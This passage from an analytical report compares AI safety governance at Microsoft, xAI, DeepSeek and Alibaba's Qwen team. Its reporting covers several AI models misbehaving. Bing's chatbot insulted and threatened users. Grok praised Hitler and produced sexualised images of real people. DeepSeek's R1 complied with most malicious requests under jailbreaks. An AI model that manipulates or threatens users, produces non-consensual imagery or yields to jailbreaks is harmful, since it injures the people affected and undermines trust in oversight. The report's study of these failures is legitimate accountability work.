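After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its account and confirmed that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. It also acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although the board approved it later. *The New Yorker* returned to the episode in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the magazine's finding that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

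Shaw may have repeated in good faith what colleagues told him, but a company with a working release gate should be able to look up which model it showed to the public and who approved it. Microsoft got this wrong a year and a half later, when a newspaper asked directly.

Some Indian users had noticed problems with the chatbot. Semafor found a Microsoft forum post from a user whom the bot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that the company should fix or remove the bot, and the customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which product the user meant. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates the testing to November 2022, when the bot was using the name "Sidney".

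GPT-4 may not have written those replies. Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had been testing in India since 2020. Whichever model was responsible, the complaints should have reached the people preparing to launch a chatbot in Bing, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

### Which features had the board approved?

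OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test by accident, according to Keach Hagey's book, when an employee stopped one of them in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the test during the meeting.

That same winter, Helen Toner asked for the documents behind Altman's claim that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. *The New Yorker* reported that the board had not approved two of them: a feature that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and a version that worked as a personal assistant. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations about Altman.

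Altman may have misunderstood how far the reviews had got. But the directors were relying on him, as chief executive, to tell them what the joint safety board had decided, and he had the most to gain from a favourable answer. They could have settled both matters quickly if the joint safety board had sent them its decisions directly. The two episodes contributed to the distrust that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

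### Bing's chatbot meets the public

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Google dominated search, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the market it gained would bring in $2 billion a year. Nadella said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

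OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. OpenAI warned that it might take time to reduce the Bing chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Within days of the launch, the chatbot was insulting and threatening users. It told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

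Long conversations produced most of the worst behaviour. On 17 February, ten days after the launch and one day after Roose's article, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. The limits made the chatbot less useful, but they worked well enough for Microsoft to start relaxing them within days.

The correction came soon after the public launch, but much longer after the complaints from India in November. Scott told Roose that problems of this kind were impossible to discover in a laboratory. That was a reasonable defence of testing a chatbot on a small number of real users, but Microsoft had already done that in India and had received warnings.

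The launch was a poor decision even though it did little lasting damage. The partner that built the model had warned Microsoft about strange answers, and Microsoft could have limited the length of conversations as easily before the launch as after it. In a set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of the product team would attack high-risk systems before deployment to find their faults.

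### Microsoft AI

In March 2024 Nadella created the Microsoft AI division under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman brought most of the staff of his startup, Inflection, including its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, but did not buy the company. Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026) recounts Nadella's letter to staff, which put Suleyman in charge of consumer AI products, including the assistant Copilot, and had him report directly to Nadella.

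Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft, and so the new division, from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and limited how much computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. A new agreement, reached when OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025, removed the ban.

Days later, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that Simonyan and other senior researchers joined it, and that Suleyman promised safer models designed around human needs. In March 2026 Nadella put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, in charge of Copilot and left Suleyman to concentrate on models. That month Microsoft also hired three leading researchers connected with the Allen Institute for AI,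 a nonprofit lab in Seattle, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*.

One of them, the institute's former chief executive Ali Farhadi, was running the Superintelligence team by August. Suleyman remains chief executive of Microsoft AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). Suleyman launched the team to go beyond artificial general intelligence, but Farhadi replied "I don't understand what that means" when asked about the term in GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026).

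Farhadi's priorities suit a company with business customers. His team wants good general models and cheaper specialised ones for fields such as coding, cybersecurity and medicine. Microsoft also wants to depend less on OpenAI. For now, these priorities make the team less like an AI-first lab than its name suggests, and may reduce the pressure to release the most powerful model first. Microsoft can also sell other developers' models while its own are late.

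### Who reviews the new lab's models?

Microsoft AI uses the central review and also does its own testing. The developers identified the main risks of its first image model, MAI-Image-1, and tested the model with and without its safety filters. It sometimes added children to pictures when nobody had asked for them, so the developers made the filters stricter, accepting that these would also block some harmless pictures. Microsoft AI then built its own testing platform for the second model, MAI-Image-2, but the model still went through central tests before Microsoft offered it to outside developers, and those tests led to further safeguards.

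The developers of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, likewise identified its risks, including misuse for cyberattacks. Microsoft's paper *MAI-Thinking-1* describes the model's development, evaluation and safety work as entirely in-house. Microsoft gave the model to selected customers first and opened a public preview in August 2026.

The lab has also begun to write its own principles, publishing a draft code of conduct for public consultation in September 2026. Suleyman described it as a kind of constitution for the lab's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long and is due to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules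 for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026).

Rules about how a model should behave don't determine who can stop its release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies across the company and covers dangers to national security and public safety, so the lab can't simply replace it with the code. But it is not publicly known whether Crampton's office has delayed any of the lab's models, or whether it could do so against Suleyman's wishes. Suleyman reports to Nadella and Crampton works under Smith, so a serious dispute would probably go to Nadella, who was reportedly pressing for speed in 2022.

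Microsoft also loses a source of criticism when it builds its own models. OpenAI knew GPT-4 well enough to warn Microsoft that it was moving too fast with Bing, though Microsoft ignored the advice. No partner company knows the MAI models that well. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have agreements to test Microsoft's systems. They could partly take on that role if they see a model early enough and Microsoft acts on their advice.

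## xAI: a stand-alone lab with few internal checks, later absorbed by SpaceX

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, describing it as a safer alternative to OpenAI, which he had helped to found. xAI had fewer people checking its models than OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody inside it had clear authority to overrule Musk. This is not what one would expect if a company devoted to AI tends to be more careful than a division of a larger firm, especially since xAI had no older business to protect and Musk had been warning about the dangers of AI for years.

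Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He announced the company in July with eleven co-founders, mostly researchers from other leading labs. Its stated aim was to understand the universe. That November, it released its chatbot, Grok, to users of Musk's social network X.

xAI was at first a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year, and to publish a report. This was a weak check, since the outsider could not stop a release. xAI dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC.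 Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity.

In March 2025 xAI bought X in a share exchange that valued the lab at $80 billion and the social network at $33 billion after debts. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the combined business on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share (Reuters, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, 2026). Musk was chief executive of both companies (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). SpaceX later renamed the lab SpaceX Super Intelligence, though its safety documents still use the name xAI.

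### "Everyone's job"

xAI worked at great speed, and says it built its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days. It could also cut staff quickly. *Business Insider* reported in September 2025 that the company had laid off about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled data for training Grok.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Two more co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in the same week of February 2026, after which half of the founding members were gone (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*). Both posted friendly farewells, but Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

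*The Washington Post* reported that month that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. According to CNN, three employees who worked on safety and on Grok's behaviour had recently left, around the time Musk complained in a meeting about restrictions on the company's image generator. Musk replied on X to such criticism, saying that safety was everyone's job and that separate safety departments had no power and were meant to reassure outsiders. He gave SpaceX as an example of a company that managed without one.

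He was right that some safety departments are powerless, as NASA's was before the loss of Columbia. But the investigators recommended giving safety staff authority, and SpaceX relies on more than its employees' sense of duty. Unlike xAI, which needed no outside approval for Grok, SpaceX needs a government licence to launch a rocket, and NASA had to certify its capsule before astronauts could fly in it.

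A former employee has given a different account of Musk's role. Devin Kim joined xAI as an engineer in 2024 and soon had a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba, his supervisor, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

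These are one side's claims in a dispute over a dismissal. If they are true, xAI depended too heavily on Musk, even though he was not the obstacle in this case. Kim had no safety committee or independent director to go to when his manager refused, and a chief executive who also runs several other companies may not notice when someone ignores his instructions.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

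A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before any user's question. Changing it takes minutes and needs no retraining, so a company can alter the behaviour of a model used by millions of people without anything like a product launch.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it. Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and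 have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily limited Grok's text replies and removed the new instructions. In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led Grok to answer extremist posts with extremist replies.

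The changes in February and May went ahead without a second person's approval. xAI did not name whoever was responsible in May, so outsiders cannot tell how senior they were. The July failure is more worrying because xAI did not call the update behind it unauthorised. Either reviewers had approved it, or the controls promised in May did not cover that part of the system. Testing Grok on a few hundred hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem. It is not publicly known who approved the update, although Musk had complained publicly about Grok's political answers and had announced days earlier that the company had improved Grok.

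xAI corrected each fault within a day or so, faster than OpenAI dealt with its flattering GPT-4o update. It had the advantage that Grok's worst answers were public. Publishing the prompts was also a real improvement, and few competitors did the same. But three failures of a similar kind in five months suggest that the company was better at removing bad instructions than at preventing them.

### Grok 4 arrives without its safety report

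xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts. It published no system card, although it said it had tested the model internally (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results.

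Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI unusually bluntly. Barak called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Marks called the launch "reckless". Both worked for competitors, and Marks admitted that the other labs' practices had problems too, but their complaint was fair because nobody outside xAI could tell whether its tests were any good.

Users soon found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, sometimes searched for Musk's views first, a fault that a system card might have disclosed. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its maker and so looked for what the company or Musk might think. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this.

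xAI published the missing report, its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It covered the model's vulnerability to abuse, tendencies such as deception, and abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Google had been three weeks late with the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, so this kind of lapse is not peculiar to AI-first labs. What xAI lacked was a rule that tied the launch date to the publication of results. Musk presented the launch himself, and a safety team of two or three people could hardly have made him wait.

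After that, xAI published these reports routinely. It issued cards for Grok 4 Fast (2025) in September and Grok 4.1 (2025) in November. In the November card, it described filters that rejected requests involving biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

### Sexualised images of real people

About a month later, xAI gave all Grok users on X tools to create and edit images. People quickly discovered that if they replied to a woman's photograph and asked Grok to undress her, Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced around three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

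xAI first restricted the tool on 9 January 2026, when it limited image generation on X to paying customers. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On 14 January California's attorney general opened an investigation, and X said it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. California followed two days later with a letter demanding that xAI stop the creation of such images at once (Axios, *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors*, 2026). British and European regulators opened investigations that month as well. A large group of American attorneys general asked xAI how it would remove existing images and let people decide whether Grok could edit their pictures (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*).

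Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to compete through sexual content, and that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The state also alleges that Grok can still produce such images and advises users how to get round its limits. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age.

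New Mexico filed its own suit on 1 December and named Musk personally. The state says employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned that Grok tended to produce this material, but its announcement does not date the warnings (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). The dates matter because a tester's warning before December would mean that somebody overruled or ignored it, while a complaint in January would show only that the company was slow.

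xAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, told Rankin that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent", and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July it had sued one user it accused of making abuse images with Grok (Maruf, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). Pursuing such people is reasonable, but users needed little ingenuity to produce a bikini picture of a stranger, and xAI had advertised that Grok would handle "spicy" requests.

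This was by far the worst decision of the three episodes. The harm was easy to foresee, since "nudify" apps had existed for years, and the victims had never agreed to use Grok. xAI lacked somebody with the authority to hold the feature back until it blocked requests to undress people. The first restriction took about two weeks and stopped only people who did not pay. Several departments at Meta had approved chatbot rules that they should have rejected, whereas xAI had hardly any reviewers at all.

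### What xAI's safety framework asks for

xAI's February 2025 draft of a safety framework applied only to future models that it had not yet begun to develop. The company promised an update within three months and took six.

The August 2025 version set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Publishing the limits was useful because outsiders could check them, but a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have met the second one. xAI also promised to let employees report breaches anonymously and to make named people responsible for particular risks.

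In the same document, xAI described Grok's presence on X as a safety measure because the company could monitor its public answers and respond quickly. This worked tolerably well for the antisemitic posts, but it did not protect the people in the pictures, who were harmed as soon as Grok's answers were public. The framework concentrated on catastrophes that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a model could satisfy it and still edit photographs in harmful ways.

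The December 2025 version was written to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. The current framework, from June 2026, is more demanding. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It makes testing a condition of public release, and xAI promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the rules for accepting a risk contain no numbers like those in the August 2025 version, and they do not specify which person or committee decides.

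### What changed under SpaceX

xAI kept publishing safety reports after the merger. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, assessed all the main dangers in the framework. For Grok 4.5, though, xAI wrote that the card's primary purpose was to describe the model's capabilities. In September SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 with new safeguards, and said the model had set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Outside reviewers were less impressed, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

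New legal duties explain the stronger framework better than the change of owner does. The December version, which came before the merger, cites Californian law, and the June version borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. There is also no public evidence that SpaceX gave anyone outside the lab the power to refuse a release.

The merger did change the lab's finances. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, which Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's data centres. That income means SpaceX has less need to sell Grok quickly. SpaceX also has more to lose from a scandal, since the states are now suing the parent company. Both are reasons for greater caution, but less than a year has passed and any effect is not yet visible.

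### A founder's control and the type of company

xAI is close to a natural experiment, because the lab changed from one type of company to another while the same man remained in charge. Its safety practice changed less than its ownership did. Meta points the same way. It is a platform company and xAI began as a start-up, but at both, a founder whom nobody could dismiss reportedly found the restrictions on a chatbot or image tool too tight, and the people responsible for those restrictions had little power to resist him.

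When founders have concentrated control of a lab, its safety practice follows their priorities, so the lab isn't necessarily careless. Anthropic's founders also have great power over their company, and they have used some of it to hold back a model and delay a training run. But a founder's public statements are a poor guide to those priorities, since Musk had been among the most vocal in warning about AI.

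xAI's record may also be partly due to its starting years after its rivals, trying to catch up, and being small when it made its worst mistakes. Google and Microsoft also launched chatbots too early under hired chief executives, so replacing xAI's founder would not have removed the pressure to launch early. But xAI could have afforded the kind of checks those companies had. Their reviewers could at least object on the record, and Microsoft's central office had sometimes stopped a product.

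*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that the law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. At xAI, such a committee might have given Kim somewhere to take his complaint. It would have had little effect on the image generator if Musk could choose and dismiss its members, so the law would also have to protect their seats.

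## DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team: the same contrast in China

China has both types of developer. DeepSeek does little except research on AI models. The Qwen team works inside Alibaba, which runs some of China's largest shopping sites and sells cloud computing. Both let people download the weights of many of their models, both need chips that the United States restricts, and both must satisfy the same regulators before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

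### A lab paid for by a hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. The lab grew out of the fund's deep-learning research branch, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. In May 2023 High-Flyer announced the lab as a separate organisation that would pursue human-level AI (于, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*).

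High-Flyer paid for everything at first, so DeepSeek had no outside investors and little need for customers. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that money had never been the problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. He thought big companies' existing businesses were partly a burden.

He described a lab with no departments or fixed roles. Anyone with an idea could use the computing cluster without asking permission, and management gave more people and chips to ideas that showed promise. One young researcher's interest in how models handle memory led to a method that cut memory use for part of the work to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount.

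Liang gave a similar account in a 2026 meeting whose minutes leaked that July. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, quotes him as saying that staff have no performance targets, seldom work overtime and can spend half their time as they like. "We don't really have an organization," he said. Royle describes the meeting as a discussion with staff, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was talking to investors. If so, he may have made the company sound freer than it is to appeal to them.

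*DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) describes DeepSeek's research team as having roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else. A researcher worried about a model could take the problem straight to Liang, while a researcher at Google would have to go through layers of management. But a lab without fixed roles may also have nobody whose job is to look for such problems. And if researchers can start experiments without approval, nobody has to check them first.

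DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety, and ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence never came up in the 2026 meeting. This is weak evidence about what staff believe, since investors may not have asked. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a Chinese conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and that technology companies should warn the public about it.

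### DeepSeek starts to look like other start-ups

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of the money himself, which helped him keep control. A second round followed, and by November 冯 put the valuation above 500 billion yuan.

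According to Hale (2026, *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI*), DeepSeek also wanted to at least double the size of every department. In September it was reportedly about to hire its first finance chief and preparing to list its shares (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire its first CFO as it aims for public listing*). A structure that works for a few hundred people who all know Liang may stop working as the company grows.

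Several well-known researchers left DeepSeek in the months before its first funding round, including Luo Fuli, who went to Xiaomi, and Guo Daya, who went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Feng says that turnover was not especially high, and that few departures have become public since DeepSeek began raising money. Senior staff now hold valuable share options, which give them a reason to stay but also make it expensive to fall out with Liang.

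DeepSeek is therefore taking on some of the pressures that OpenAI faced after it first accepted investors in 2019. OpenAI's nonprofit board could legally dismiss the chief executive, but no outside body is publicly known to have that power over Liang.

### Qwen's place in Alibaba

Until 2026 the Qwen team belonged to Tongyi Lab, which reported to Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business (TechNode, 2026). Giving models away helped that business because developers who started with a free Qwen model sometimes went on to buy Alibaba Cloud services, and their feedback improved the next version, as Cheng explains in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. DeepSeek also earns money from its models, mostly from business customers, but has no large cloud division whose sales it must support.

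By March 2026, a core team of slightly more than 100 people had released more than 400 open Qwen models. ByteDance's equivalent team reportedly had nearly 2,000 people. Qwen staff complained that outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the team's own supply was limited. Zhou acknowledged the shortage and blamed "several historical factors". A stand-alone lab may also be short of chips, but it has no parent company selling computing power to outside customers.

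Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen since 2022, submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026 and announced it on X overnight. Pan and Chen, writing for Reuters, cite a Chinese report that Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned too. Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding, had left in January. None of the three gave a public reason for leaving.

Cheng's account, which draws on Qwen employees, suggests that a reorganisation contributed. Lin had wanted the people working on language, images, video and code to work more closely together, but Alibaba was planning to divide Qwen by function and merge the parts with other teams. At an emergency meeting on 4 March, executives told staff that the reorganisation was an expansion and had nothing to do with internal politics. Alibaba's head of personnel admitted that the company had not communicated well enough.

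Alibaba soon formed a task force on model development under chief executive Eddie Wu and two technology chiefs (Reuters, *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit*, 2026). On 16 March it put Qwen, Tongyi Lab and other AI businesses into a group that Wu runs directly (Reuters, *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group*, 2026). In April Tongyi became a business unit under Zhou (CnTechPost, *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit*, 2026).

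In June, Alibaba merged the unit into a new division called Token Foundry, again under Wu, and Zhou became chief scientist and head of a new research institute. Chen (2026) reported this in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* for the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba bought in 2016. DoNews' Chinese commentary *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026) argues that each move gave Zhou a grander title but less control of daily work.

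In September Alibaba appointed Dayiheng Liu, a long-standing Qwen researcher, to lead Qwen's language model team, according to two employees (The Information, *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). In November the Qwen team denied that its new head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left, and threatened to sue the publisher of the rumour (TechNode, *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor*, 2026).

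There are now fewer managers between Qwen and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu, which could help a serious warning reach him. But Wu's task is to coordinate the company's AI businesses and build the models into them. Moving Qwen closer to him tied it more closely to the rest of Alibaba, as the 2023 merger tied DeepMind more closely to the rest of Google.

### What the companies have published about safety

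In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The signatories promised to test models for serious dangers, be open about what models can do, and set up internal structures to manage risks. The commitments resemble those that AI companies made at the Seoul summit earlier that year, which only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). However, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, so outsiders had no thresholds to check either company against.

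DeepSeek's most detailed safety report appeared with its paper on the R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. The journal's reviewers had asked for more information, including about safety. DeepSeek tested R1 on public benchmarks and its own questions, in several languages, and with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of an early GPT-4o, and found that the filters on DeepSeek's own service made it safer. Jailbreaks made every tested model much less safe, and open models such as R1 and Qwen2.5 were among the most vulnerable.

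This was useful and fairly frank, but it came too late for anyone deciding whether to use R1 at launch. DeepSeek also did not make it a regular part of its papers. The contents list of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its next major model, lists sections on architecture, training and performance but none on safety.

DeepSeek may evaluate risks more than it discloses. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a report from unnamed sources that the company had privately assessed its models for frontier risks, meaning dangers to public safety and social stability. They could not establish what the assessment covered or when it took place, and DeepSeek did not comment.

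The Qwen team has published some safety work. Its 2024 report on Qwen2 compared how often that model and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. In 2025 the team released Qwen3Guard, a free model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Developers can use it to protect their own products, but they can't learn from it how Alibaba decides whether a powerful new model is safe to release.

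### Outside tests and the people who ran them

The best-known government test of DeepSeek came from the United States, a rival of China. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When its testers used a common jailbreak, an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a congressman who hoped the report would help pass a ban on using DeepSeek on government devices.

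The centre belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, which is a reason for caution about the comparisons it chose. But evaluators with different interests found weaknesses too. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 in January 2025 and reported that the model blocked none. Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, had no obvious reason to help an American campaign against DeepSeek. They cited Cisco's result and tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese, and their paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), reported "significant safety deficiencies".

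In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, published safety and security evaluations of 15 models that write code: two from DeepSeek, nine from Qwen and four from Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT did not say which models received which rating. The results therefore can't be used to compare DeepSeek with Qwen, though they could have been the fairest comparison available. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, which may make it reluctant to embarrass them.

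CAICT also tested R1 with Ant Group, a financial company part-owned by Alibaba. They found sensitive content in 6 percent of the model's written reasoning, which checking only the final answer could miss. This connection to Alibaba gives Ant an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible and would apply to any model that shows its reasoning.

These tests support the conclusion that R1 was easy to misuse in 2025. They don't show whether DeepSeek is more or less careful than Alibaba, because the evaluators used different questions and the one institute that tested both withheld the names.

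### Company type or national conditions?

Chinese law explains part of what the companies have in common. Regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Neither Liang nor Wu can overrule this requirement, which gives both companies a strong reason to filter political content but much less reason to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. China does not require regular red-teaming of the kind Microsoft does, according to Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor cited by ChinAI. The rules for frontier models depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

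The government's caution may also partly explain why Chinese companies publish little about AI risks. Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's approach leads companies to keep this information confidential. A Chinese company that publishes less than Anthropic may therefore be testing less, or it may be reporting to officials instead of the public.

Releasing a model openly limits either company's control over it afterwards, as it did for Meta with Llama. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, into a version that Huawei said almost always avoids politically sensitive subjects. Others could retrain it to remove safeguards. Alibaba has the same problem with Qwen despite being a large company.

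American export controls contribute to the shortage of computing power at both companies, which may leave less capacity for safety tests as well as for training. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Alibaba's internal arguments over who gets its chips result more clearly from the type of company it is, since the Qwen team has to compete with paying cloud customers.

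Company type also plausibly explains why Alibaba could reorganise Qwen three times in four months to suit its wider business, while DeepSeek kept a simple structure around its founder. Qwen's many models fit Alibaba's cloud strategy too, but a small team that releases hundreds of models has less time to test each one. DeepSeek has the advantage of releasing fewer, yet it has not published a safety report with every major model.

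Much less is known about how either company handles safety internally than about how the American developers do. Alibaba set up a technology ethics committee with outside advisers in 2022, but it is not publicly known whether it reviews Qwen models or can delay one. Nor is it known how many people work on safety at DeepSeek, whom they report to or who approves a release. Neither company is publicly known to have held back a model because of a safety test.

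## Ratings, staff data and legal duties compared across the companies

Incidents are an uneven basis for comparing AI companies because outsiders hear a lot about a company whose staff leak documents or whose chatbot posts in public, and very little about DeepSeek or Alibaba. Raters assess every company on the same questions, but they mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

### Scores for risk culture

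SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, compared twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looking only at their safety frameworks. It scored each framework on 65 criteria that it adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 50 percent for a reasonable approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

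Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

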